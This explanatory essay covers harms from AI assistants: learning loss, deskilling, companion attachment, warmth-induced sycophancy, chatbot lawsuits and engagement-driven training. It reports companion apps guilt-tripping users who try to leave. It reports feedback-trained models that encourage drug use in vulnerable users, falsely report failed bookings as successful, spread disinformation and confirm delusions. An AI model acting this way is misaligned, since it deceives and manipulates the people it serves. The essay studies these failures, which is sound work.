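Eight weeks of covert persuasion barely changed anyone's political views, but other effects of assistants may build up with use. A student who gets every answer from a chatbot may never learn to solve the problems, and a lonely person may come to depend on a companion app. The most useful evidence on these harms comes from experiments that give people the same model with different interface designs.

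### Two ways to give students the same model

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) reports an experiment with nearly 1,000 high school students in Turkey. In each session, a teacher reviewed a math topic, the students practiced on assigned problems, and then they took an exam without any help. During practice, one group used GPT Base, a plain chat window running GPT-4. Another used GPT Tutor, which had the same model and the same kind of window but was instructed to give hints instead of answers. A control group had only textbooks and notes.

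| Group | Practice score, compared with control | Exam score, compared with control |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | About the same |

These are relative differences. If the control group had averaged 30 points out of 100 on the exam, the GPT Base students would have averaged about 25.

Bastani and colleagues conclude that students used the plain chatbot, GPT Base, as a "crutch". According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the vast majority of GPT Base students just asked for the answer, and the answer they got was right only 51% of the time. GPT Tutor was more reliable because teachers had supplied the solution to each problem and notes on common mistakes. The two versions therefore differed in accuracy as well as in how readily they gave answers, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these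 differences. Withholding answers is the more likely explanation for the better exam results with GPT Tutor, because copying a correct solution gives a student no more practice than copying a wrong one.

By the counterfactual test, the gap between the two chat groups comes from deployment, because both groups used the same weights. But Bastani and colleagues tested only one model, so they can't say how much training mattered. A model trained to teach might have protected students even in a plain chat window, and one that followed instructions poorly might have given the answers away despite the tutor's prompt.

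*Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a 2026 meta-analysis, found no significant difference in learning between platforms or model versions. This fits the idea that design matters more than the model, though the versions it mentions, such as ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4, are general ones that answer about equally readily. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners*, a 2026 study of AI mentoring for disadvantaged students, came to a similar view. Its mentor was not allowed to supply answers and instead asked students about their strategy, which seemed to help them manage their own learning.

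GPT Tutor removed the harm, but its users did no better on the exam than the control group, even though their practice scores were more than twice as high. A company that judged its product by homework scores would have counted both GPT Base and GPT Tutor as successes. The students were poor judges too, since those who used GPT Base did not think they had learned less.

The repair took little more than a longer prompt and some work by teachers, but it works only while students use that version. A student who finds the hints annoying can open an ordinary chatbot at home and ask for the answer.

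### Failing to learn a skill and losing one

Adults who learn on the job face the same problem. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 programmers, most of them junior, to complete tasks with a software library that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant. On a quiz right afterward, those with the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%. Those with the assistant had finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

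Everyone in the AI group had the same assistant, but their scores varied with how they used it. Programmers who asked for explanations or asked only conceptual questions averaged 65% or more, while those who delegated the coding averaged below 40%. The programmers chose these habits, so the more curious or capable ones may have asked better questions. The school experiment partly addresses this problem, because the researchers imposed the better habit through the tutor's instructions.

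Neither study shows anyone losing a skill they already had. The best-known evidence of such a loss is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), which examined four Polish centers that had introduced software to mark possible growths on the doctor's screen. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the software was introduced and in 22.4% of those they performed without it afterward. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could account for some of the drop.

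### Companions that are hard to leave

Attachment is harder to assess than an exam score because it isn't bad in itself. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) defines harm by comparing a person's life with two alternatives, one without the AI companion and one with a more responsibly designed companion. The second comparison is close to the definition of a contingent harm. Suppose a companion acts jealous and its user stops seeing friends. If the user would have kept seeing them with a companion that didn't act jealous, some workable version avoids the harm.

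In the randomized study *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had 981 people use ChatGPT every day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person an interface (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) and a type of conversation (personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice), which made nine groups.

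At low levels of use, people who used a voice version of the chatbot were less lonely and less dependent on it than people who used text. This advantage shrank among heavy users, especially with the neutral voice. Personal conversations slightly increased loneliness but tended to be associated with less emotional dependence than open-ended ones, and among heavy users, impersonal topics were associated with more. Steering people away from personal topics might therefore increase emotional dependence.

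The most widely repeated result is that people who used the chatbot more were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But the researchers didn't assign how much people used it, and lonely people may well talk to a chatbot more. The study also had no group without a chatbot, so it can compare designs but can't show whether using ChatGPT for a month makes people lonelier than not using it.

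Knox and colleagues suggest that designers could also change the fact that relationships with AI companions have no natural end. A companion app stays available indefinitely, whereas human friends move away or die. They quote a user of the app Replika who began to worry about what would happen to "her", his companion, if he could no longer log in, and who put off talking to her while he thought about it. Other users have described feeling guilty about deleting a companion or leaving it idle. Knox and colleagues present their causal claims as hypotheses and list many possible causes of such traits, including training data, commercial incentives and the wish to make a character believable.

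In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, Julian De Freitas and colleagues (2025) collected 1,200 replies that six popular apps gave to users' farewell messages. In five of the apps, an average of 37% of replies used tactics to keep the user from leaving, such as making them feel guilty, hinting at something they would miss, or describing the character grabbing their arm. The rate ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. It was zero for the sixth app, Flourish, which is meant to support well-being.

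In experiments with 3,300 American adults, De Freitas and colleagues then varied how a chatbot replied when users said goodbye. Manipulative replies increased how much people went on to write or read by up to 14 times. People stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. The researchers assigned the replies at random, so the wording must have caused the extra engagement.

The experiment doesn't show where the apps' replies came from. An operator could have asked for clinginess in the character's instructions, a developer could have trained it in, or a base model could have learned it from fiction in which lovers rarely part calmly. Training can also reward retention, which would make goodbyes an obvious thing to optimize. But the result for Flourish shows that the harm is not inevitable, because a companion app can let people leave. If the apps contributed equally to the total,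 Flourish's zero is out of 200 replies, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5%.

### Warmth in the weights

A friendly persona can encourage attachment. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic* (2025), Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Hafner and Luc Rocher trained such a persona into the weights of five models, including GPT-4o. They fine-tuned each on about 1,600 conversations in which another model had rewritten the assistant's replies to sound warmer while keeping their content.

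The warm models made more mistakes on questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. Their error rate rose by 7.4 percentage points on average, and by about 12 points when the user mentioned being sad. They were also more likely to agree with a false belief. Their scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics hardly changed, so a developer who relied on such tests could release a warm model without noticing the problem.

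Ibrahim and colleagues also trained some models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. These models stayed about as accurate as the originals, so fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the warm models' lower accuracy. Using the system prompt to ask the original models to be warm also reduced accuracy, but the drop was smaller and less consistent.

This case is hard to classify because choosing a persona is a product decision, and a similar decision might explain why the café owner's assistant is cheerful. But only the weights changed here, so by the counterfactual test the lost accuracy came from training. When the system prompt supplied the warmth, accuracy fell by less, and that loss came from deployment. A product manager's decision can therefore cause harm at either stage, depending on who carries it out and how.

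Blaming the form of the objective would also be misleading, because both the warm and the cold models learned by predicting the next token of example replies, and only the examples differed. A manager who ordered a warmer assistant without checking its accuracy would bear a good share of the responsibility, whichever team did the work.

The experiment also does not show that warmth inherently reduces accuracy. The training conversations came from ordinary use and probably contained few cases of an assistant kindly telling someone that they were wrong. A developer could write thousands of these, such as "I can see how much this café means to you, and I'm worried about that street after six." Until someone trains a model on such examples and measures the result, we can conclude at most that the trade-off is necessary in practice.

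### Whether conversation itself is to blame

The remedies discussed so far all keep the chat window. In *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?*, Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues (2026) say they think the window is a large part of the problem. They discuss ELIZA, a simple 1960s program that imitated a therapist. Its inventor, Joseph Weizenbaum, was disturbed by how quickly people came to feel that it understood them.

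They argue, roughly, that a search engine returns a list of sources to compare and a spreadsheet displays its formulas, whereas a chatbot usually gives a single fluent answer, so the user sees neither the alternatives nor the steps in between. In their view, the conversational form also discourages disagreement, because people keep the habits of cooperative talk even when they know they are talking to software. They add that the chatbot often ends by suggesting next steps, which feel like a choice but rarely include disputing what it just said.

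The same features encourage attachment. Conversation takes little effort and is available at any hour, so someone who came for help with homework can end up confiding about their mental health in the same window. Ghosh and colleagues worry that constant, affirming company will make human friends, who are sometimes busy or annoyed, harder to tolerate.

They would like more tools for particular tasks, with sliders, visual displays and structured forms instead of open-ended chat. They sort harms into those of the model, the interface and the deployment. They use "deployment" to mean effects on labor, the environment and economic power, so their "interface" harms would count as deployment harms under the broader definition.

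The school experiment is a good test of this argument because students using GPT Tutor still typed questions into a chat window and got fluent replies, yet they did as well on the exam as students with no AI. Flourish is also a chatbot, and it did not try to keep users from leaving. A conversational interface is therefore not sufficient to cause either harm.

People can lose skills or form attachments even when the technology can't hold a conversation. As part of their evidence that AI erodes skills, Ghosh and colleagues cite the Polish study of endoscopists, whose software only highlighted spots on a screen. Knox and colleagues recall the Tamagotchi, a pocket-sized digital pet of the 1990s that couldn't converse with its owner. It died if neglected, which distressed many children. Some well-cared-for Tamagotchis found a partner and left instead of dying, and Knox and colleagues suggest that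 companion apps could borrow this kind of happy ending.

In each of the skills studies, the tool does the part of the work that people would have learned from. A button marked "solve" would probably have hurt the Turkish students as much as GPT Base did. Part of Ghosh and colleagues' proposed solution reflects this, since they want tools that leave users to frame the problem and interpret the result.

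A weaker version of their claim is still plausible, namely that conversation makes these harms more likely than other interfaces would. To test it, researchers would have to give people the same tasks and the same model, some through a chat window and others through a structured tool, and compare the two groups after a few months. The OpenAI and MIT study comes closest. It found that the form of conversation matters, but it compared voice with text, and both are conversation. Ghosh and colleagues accept that better chatbots are possible, such as ones that present several answers to a debatable question, and that conversation helps some people with disabilities and people learning a language. They criticize its near-monopoly as an interface. That may be the stronger point, since students can avoid GPT Tutor only because they always have easy access to a general-purpose chatbot that will answer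 anything.

### Reasonable alternative design

American courts face a similar question when someone sues over a dangerous product. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of the law that the American Law Institute published in 1998, calls a design defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risks and the product was not reasonably safe without it. This is close to asking whether a harm is contingent, with "reasonable" in place of "workable". A court considers what the alternative would cost, whether the product would still be useful and whether the change would create new dangers.

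GPT Tutor would make a strong exhibit in such a case. It ran on the same model, cost little more and was at least as useful in practice. (Poor exam results are not the sort of injury that product liability usually covers.)

The law's test is easier to meet in one respect, because the alternative only has to reduce the risk, not bring it below some acceptable level. Economic necessity is also a weaker excuse in court than in the market. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for lacking radios, although few tugs had them, reasoning that a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

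Some states don't require plaintiffs to prove that a safer design existed. Florida's Supreme Court decided in 2015 that plaintiffs can rely on what an ordinary consumer would expect of the product. California also allows that argument, or plaintiffs can ask the court to weigh the design's risks against its benefits, with a safer alternative as one factor. Under the consumer expectations test, a company could lose even if the harm were inherent to chatbots, provided that ordinary people didn't expect it. The two best-known chatbot cases come from these two states.

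### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia sued in federal court in Florida after her 14-year-old son, who had been using companion characters on the app Character.AI, died by suicide. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go forward, including wrongful death, but dismissed one for intentional infliction of emotional distress (Bloomberg Law, *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide*, 2025).

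The company argued that its chatbot was a service, which would put it outside product liability. Conway treated the chatbot as a product for these claims because the claims were about specific design features, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The company also argued that its users had a constitutional right to receive the chatbot's words. Conway accepted that the company could raise its users' rights, but was not prepared at that stage to hold that the output was protected speech.

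At this stage of a case, a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether they would support a legal claim, so Conway did not find that the app was defective or that it caused the death. In January 2026, Law360 reported, Google and Character Technologies agreed to settle suits over harm to underage users, including the suicides of two teenagers. Garcia's suit was among them, though her lawyers at the Tech Justice Law Project still listed it as active in February. A settlement does not resolve the question of a safer design.

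The ruling has still mattered as an early example of judges looking at one feature at a time. According to Chambers and Partners' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), courts taking this approach ask whether a particular default, warning or safeguard works like something that product law already covers. Plaintiffs then don't have to prove that software in general is a product.

### Raine v. OpenAI and the cases that joined it

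Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025, after their teenage son Adam's suicide. They allege defective design and failure to warn, and argue in part that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. They also allege that OpenAI already had an alternative design. According to the complaint, as summarized in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), the company uses technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to do the same for conversations about self-harm.

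If this is true, it answers the objection that blocking was impossible, but it is harder to say whether blocking would have been reasonable. A request for song lyrics is easier to recognize than despair, which a person may reveal gradually over many evenings. Abruptly ending the conversation could also make matters worse. On the day of the suit, OpenAI published a post describing how it planned to improve the way it blocks content and directs people to emergency services.

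In February 2026 a judge grouped the Raine suit with eleven others, over the Raines' objection and with OpenAI's support, and paused them all until a new judge took over. The petition for the grouping, which appears with the order in the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to foster dependence through memory of intimate details, human-like mannerisms, sycophancy, persistent attempts to prolong conversations, and constant availability.

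Each of these would need a different alternative. An operator can switch memory off, which also reduces sycophancy in many models, though correcting sycophancy itself may require retraining. Constant availability is the hardest to call a defect, because someone in trouble at four in the morning has few other sources of help. An operator could still limit the length of each conversation.

By December 1, 2026, the group had grown to 33 suits, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The order that grouped the first twelve decided only where and how the courts would handle them. OpenAI calls ChatGPT "a software-based service" in its filings, which suggests it will repeat the argument that failed for Character Technologies.

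One of the newer complaints includes a comparison close to the counterfactual test. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After Teen’s Fatal Overdose*, the parents of a teenager who died of an overdose allege that earlier versions of ChatGPT sometimes refused questions about drug use, while GPT-4o gave their son more direct guidance and drew on his history of drug use. If an earlier version did refuse, that would be evidence that a safer design was feasible. But to show what made the difference, someone would have to give both versions the same messages with the same memory many times.

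Another suit, over a murder-suicide, is in federal court. In another procedural ruling, Judge Richard Seeborg declined in April 2026 to dismiss or pause it in favor of a related state case, Courthouse News reported.

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on October 14 (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The eight states mainly allege that OpenAI advertised its products as safe when they were not. They also allege that the company set out to build dependency, and cite sycophancy and imitated emotion as signs of this. The deception claim doesn't depend on whether a better chatbot was possible, since a company can mislead people about a danger that nobody knows how to remove.

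The closest thing to a finding on interface design and dependence comes from a social media case. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* reports that in March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features that harmed young users. The verdict shows that jurors can be persuaded that a feature caused a dependence that developed over years. It doesn't establish anything about chatbots, whose replies differ with every user.

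### Proving that a different chatbot would have helped

National Law Review suggests that it may be hard to argue about alternative designs for language models, because no programmer wrote the reply that caused the harm. It quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote in 2025 that nobody knows precisely why a model chooses one word over another.

This defense is weaker than it looks. Bastani and colleagues didn't know why GPT-4 gave the replies it did either, but they still measured what happened when they changed its instructions. Doctors likewise established that some drugs work long before anyone knew how. A plaintiff needs evidence that the dangerous reply occurs less often with a different prompt, set of weights or interface, and repeated trials can provide it.

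The more serious difficulty is moving from a rate to a person. Suppose a harm occurs with probability R₀ under the existing design and R₁ under the alternative, and that the alternative creates no new victims. The chance that it would have spared a given victim is then

$$\frac{R_0-R_1}{R_0}$$

Civil courts generally ask whether something is more likely than not, so statistics alone can establish that a design caused a death only if the alternative would have cut the risk by more than half. A safeguard that prevented 40% of such deaths would save many lives, yet on these figures alone every family could lose. But families in these cases usually also have the app's record of the conversations. If, in that record, a teenager hesitates and the chatbot talks him out of telling his parents, a jury can consider what a better reply might have done for him in particular.

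## When user engagement becomes the training signal

A chatbot company's conversation records may be shown to a jury, but the company can also train its next model on them. When it does, the training objective and deployment become hard to separate.

### From a button to the next model

Suppose the company behind the café owner's assistant wants more people to come back each week. It first has to choose something to count, such as thumbs-up clicks, messages per conversation or the share of users who return. The owner is pleased to hear that his plan is bold, so he clicks thumbs-up, and the product records the click.

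A developer can train a reward model on millions of users' thumbs-up clicks and optimize the next assistant against it. Or it can build several candidate models, try each on a small group of users, and release the one that gets the most thumbs-up clicks. Either way, the clicks affect every product that uses the resulting model, including products without a thumbs-up button, such as an airline's assistant.

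Choosing between finished models by user approval can have the same effect as training on clicks. Suppose a developer builds ten candidates and keeps the one users like best. If approval and flattery both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.5 across candidates, the chosen model will on average be 1.54 standard deviations above the mean in approval and 0.77 above it in flattery, even if no reward measured either. If the developer then chooses the same way among ten variations on that model, with the same spread, flattery rises by another 0.77 standard deviations on average.

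The counterfactual test needs an extra step to deal with this. Let T(D) be the training that results when a developer uses data from deployment D. Changing the product from D₀ to D₁ then has two effects on the rate of harm:

$$\text{immediate}=H(T_0,D_1)-H(T_0,D_0),\qquad \text{delayed}=H\big(T(D_1),D\big)-H\big(T(D_0),D\big)$$

Here T₀ is the current model's training and D is whatever product the next model runs in. Adding thumbs-up buttons has almost no immediate effect, because the current model replies exactly as before. The delayed effect could be large. A test that holds the weights fixed would miss it, so measuring it requires following the change through another round of training.

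A company can interrupt this loop at any step by measuring something other than engagement, using clicks only to find faults, or refusing to release a model that flatters users.

### Selecting replies that keep people talking

Chai Research tried an early form of training on user engagement in its app, where millions of daily users chat with characters that play friends, mentors or fictional figures. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert et al., 2023) describes reward models that learned from what users did, without paid raters. One predicted whether the user would keep writing, another whether the user would accept the reply rather than press a button for a new one, and a third whether both would happen.

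The app used these reward models to choose among several replies (best-of-N sampling), so the chatbot's weights stayed the same. Chai gave each version to a separate group of new users for 30 days and compared the results with the same chatbot without a reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users returning on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps writing | +23.6% | +12.1% |
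| The user doesn't ask for a new reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes. If 10% of users would have returned on day 30 anyway, the best version would have brought back 13%.

"Engagement" evidently covers more than one thing. Conversations lengthened the most when the chatbot favored replies predicted to keep people writing, but avoiding replies that people rejected improved retention twice as much. The first measure also counts the last reply in every conversation as a failure, so a kind "good night" scores badly and a guilt trip that provokes an angry answer scores well. In the farewell experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, anger was one of the reasons people stayed.

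Irvine and colleagues didn't measure users' well-being, so the extra visits may have been harmless fun. They planned a "data fly-wheel" that would alternately retrain the chatbot and the reward model on the latest conversations, so that conversations with each new version of the chatbot would help train the next.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI trained its April 2025 update to GPT-4o on users' reactions, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered people. OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* on April 29 and a longer explanation on May 2.

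According to the longer account, the update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One was the reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI then put the combined model through its usual review. Offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new model and compares them with the rest, people seemed to like it.

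Some of the expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but its release process included no test for it. The company gave the favorable numbers more weight than the testers' misgivings and released the model, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

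The user trial was a poor check on the new reward because both relied on the same kind of evidence. OpenAI says its measures in such trials include thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, usage patterns, and users' choices between two responses. If people's clicks favor agreement, a model trained on clicks should do well in a trial that counts them. The testers, by contrast, judged the model partly against OpenAI's published rules, which discourage sycophancy.

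OpenAI was more certain about the cause in its first account than in its second. In the first, it said without qualification that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and that this had led to the flattery. Three days later, its "early assessment" was that each of the changes may have contributed once they were combined. It believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the clicks had "likely" added to the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that this happened broadly.

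Changes that each look harmless could do this together. Suppose the original reward favors correction over agreement by 1 point, and each of three changes shifts the balance 0.4 points toward agreement. Any one change leaves correction ahead by 0.6 points and any two leave it ahead by 0.2, but all three put agreement ahead by 0.2. Training then starts to make agreement more common, as the result from Shapira and colleagues predicts, though undoing any one of the changes would prevent this.

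OpenAI established that the update made GPT-4o more sycophantic and that its review missed this, but it only suspected that the click signal was an important cause of the sycophancy. Testing that would require training the same update without the click signal and comparing the two models, and neither account reports such a run. The rollback doesn't settle the question because it undid every change at once.

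The problem also seems to be older than the update. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reports that OpenAI's leaders began receiving puzzling emails in March from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. The model that OpenAI restored in late April may therefore have had some of the same tendency.

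The newspaper interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, according to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*. The newspaper found that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns about that spring's model, and that the company overruled the team when A/B testing showed that users kept coming back. If so, engagement influenced both the model's training, through clicks in the reward, and the decision to release it, through return visits.

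OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat behavior problems, such as deception or a bad personality, as reasons to block a release even when user trials look good. It would release some models first to volunteers who wanted to give feedback. It also planned to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction and to let people choose among several default personalities. Choosing a personality gives users more control, but some will presumably pick a flattering one.

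### What repeated training on approval can teach

The year before, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) had simulated what happens when a developer keeps training a model on users' approval. The researchers started with Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. In each round, it talked to simulated users, which were other language models that gave its replies a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers then trained the model on these ratings, repeating the process until the ratings stopped improving.

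The researchers used four settings in which they expected problems. In the first, users wanted a therapist's approval for a harmful habit. In the second, they asked whether to try something dangerous for the first time. In the third, they asked political questions that revealed their opinions. In the fourth, the assistant had to book a ticket with a tool that always failed, and the user couldn't see the error.

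Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. The model encouraged drug use and theft, and agreed with political views, however extreme. When a booking failed, it often told the user that it had succeeded. Sometimes it tried to talk the user out of the trip instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. Larger models from another family, Gemma 2, also became more harmful.

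At first, every simulated user rewarded the model for encouraging harmful habits, which is unrealistic for therapy. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a group in which only 2% of users did so. The model learned to recognize these users from their descriptions and encouraged their harmful habits, while giving everyone else sensible advice.

A calculation helps explain why such a small minority is enough. Suppose a thumbs-up counts as 1 and a thumbs-down as −1, and that 2% of users approve only of encouragement while 98% approve only of good advice. A model that gives everyone good advice then averages 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96, while one that gives each group what it likes averages 1.

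The average gain is only 0.04, but the optimal reply is determined separately for each prompt. On a prompt from someone in the 2%, encouragement scores two points higher than good advice. In theory, the size of the group doesn't change the highest-scoring reply to its members, only how many examples the model has to learn from.

This behavior is also hard to notice. If 2% of users are vulnerable, a reviewer who reads 100 random conversations has a 13% chance of seeing none of theirs. On public tests of sycophancy and toxicity, the model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored about the same as the original.

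Williams and colleagues tried safeguards with mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples did little in the therapy setting, even when they made up three quarters of the training data, but it improved scores on the public tests. A developer who relied on those tests would have been falsely reassured. Having another model remove harmful conversations before training often helped. In the booking setting, however, the assistant stopped lying and instead learned to steer people away from booking, which the filter caught less reliably.

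The users were simulated, so the experiment can't show how many real people would reward such behavior. It does show that a developer can't rely on feedback from the sensible majority to protect other users. Paid raters are safer in one respect, because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge its reply. In a product, memory and past conversations can provide the kind of detail that the experiment's user descriptions contained.

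### Competing for customers, votes and attention

The model in *On Targeted Manipulation* had to please one person at a time, while *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) made models compete for an audience. Two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. Each model wrote two versions of every message, and 20 simulated people chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning version. In the variant reported below, the model also learned to predict what the audience would think of both versions.

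The trained models won between 50.5% and 57.5% of contests against their original versions. GPT-4o then checked the messages for harmful content:

| Behavior | Qwen, before and after | Llama, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresents the product | 0.91% → 1.27% | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.70% → 7.23% | 5.08% → 6.41% |
| Elections: populist rhetoric | 26.69% → 29.87% | 23.02% → 24.97% |
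| Social media: disinformation | 1.66% → 4.79% | 7.78% → 5.53% |
| Social media: encourages harmful behavior | 1.60% → 1.86% | 0.98% → 1.37% |

Nine of the ten rates rose, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. In one pitch, the trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material.

The paper's headline percentages make the increases sound larger than they are. Its "14.0% rise in deceptive marketing" is Llama's increase from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more pitches among the 1,024 products in the test, which could easily be chance. Qwen's disinformation on social media nearly tripled, from about 17 posts to 49, which is much less likely to be chance. But Llama's disinformation fell by more than a quarter after the same kind of training, so training for popularity doesn't always make a model less truthful.

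El and Zou also showed real people pairs of product descriptions, one written by Llama before training and one after. People preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56%. The simulated customers were therefore a fair guide to real ones, at least for sales.

The training objective was still the log-loss of supervised fine-tuning, and the competition affected only the choice of examples. A company could therefore reproduce this effect without writing a reward for sales, just by repeatedly fine-tuning on the messages that sold best.

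### How people rate conversations that may harm them

The main gap in these experiments is that simulated users gave the feedback. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied real conversations with Anthropic's Claude, using other Claude models to classify them so that the researchers didn't have to read them. The study looked for disempowerment, which it defines as an assistant leading someone to believe something false, judge by values that aren't their own, or act against their own values. Because it is seldom possible to tell from a transcript what a person truly values, the study mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. That potential is severe when, for example, an assistant confirms a delusion about a government plot.

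Of 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, about one in 1,300 (0.076%) showed severe potential for distorted beliefs. At that rate, 100 million conversations a day would include 76,000 such conversations. Severe potential for distorted value judgments or distorted actions was less common, but each appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. Moderate or severe potential for any of these distortions appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software.

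Claude most often distorted beliefs by approving of what the user already thought, and rarely by making things up outright. In some conversations it answered claims of persecution with words like "CONFIRMED", and the user then made more elaborate claims. Other users sent a partner or relative messages that Claude had drafted, then regretted it and wrote things like "it wasn't me".

Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a larger share of thumbs-up than average, as did those in which the user had visibly adopted a false belief. The share was well below average when there were signs that the user had acted against their own values, which often included an expression of regret.

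This is the best evidence that real user ratings could reward harmful replies, but it is only a correlation. Each rating applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more careful answer. People who come for reassurance may just rate more generously. Some people may also want to hand over a decision, which isn't harmful in itself.

Anthropic's own reward model didn't favor the disempowering answers that users apparently preferred. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts that invited such answers, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times, and selected the answers that scored highest with a standard reward model for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. This selection didn't make disempowering answers much more or less common. Training on raw clicks could therefore have been worse than training on this reward model, which still offered no real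 protection.

### Why approval now and benefit later come apart

The man clicks thumbs-up as soon as the assistant tells him his café plan is well thought out. If the café closes eight months later, he has no button to report it, and the encouraging reply has already counted as a success. Even if he complained, the developer would struggle to trace the failure to one reply among hundreds.

Long-term results also take much longer to measure. Chai could compare conversation lengths within about 12 hours, but it needed 30 days to measure retention, and each group had to keep the same chatbot throughout. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. At that pace, by the time a six-month result arrived, the model it measured would have been updated two or three times.

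Ratings can mislead even without a delay, because people can only judge what they know. The simulated traveler approved of a booking that didn't exist. A person who starts to believe in a conspiracy during a conversation will rate the conversation from a believer's point of view. The Turkish students who used a plain chatbot did not think they had learned less, so their clicks would presumably not have revealed the problem.

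People may also be worse judges when the answer concerns their own lives. Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared low-stakes and high-stakes conversations in two of their preference datasets. In Chatbot Arena, where people rate answers to their own questions, the gap in favor of the more agreeable response rose from 7.8 points at low stakes to 16.3 at high stakes. In HH-RLHF, where paid raters act as users, it fell from 12.5 to 2.9. Someone deciding whether to quit his job has more reason to want good news than a rater pretending to make that decision. But the datasets also differ in their questions and models, so who does the rating may not fully explain the results.

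OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction should help when people come to regret what an assistant told them, but not when they never notice a problem. In the Claude conversations where people acted on false beliefs, most kept believing them. Retention is an even worse measure of benefit, because it is high among users who can no longer get through the day without the assistant.

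A developer could instead measure the benefit directly, as Bastani and colleagues did by giving students an exam without the chatbot. This works only when there is something to test. If the assistant gave advice about a business plan or a breakup, the developer may have to ask users months later how things turned out, and many may not answer.

### Whether commercial incentives decide the objective

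Some critics conclude that alignment research can do little here, because a company that earns money from use will train its models to encourage use. Chai fits this description well, since it openly chose retention as its goal. OpenAI's decision in April 2025 partly fits too.

Competition soon pushed OpenAI in the same direction again. According to The Decoder, which cites the New York Times investigation, OpenAI's head of product declared a "Code Orange" in October 2025 over what he called the greatest competitive pressure the company had ever faced. The newer GPT-5 wasn't connecting with users emotionally, and the company wanted 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

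However, OpenAI later accepted "less usage" to make ChatGPT safer, according to a New York Times article by Hill that varunprajan quotes in *Turning a big dial and constantly looking back at the audience*. If only short-term use had mattered, OpenAI would have kept the version that users came back to. Its earlier reward had also held sycophancy in check while the company was under much the same pressure to grow.

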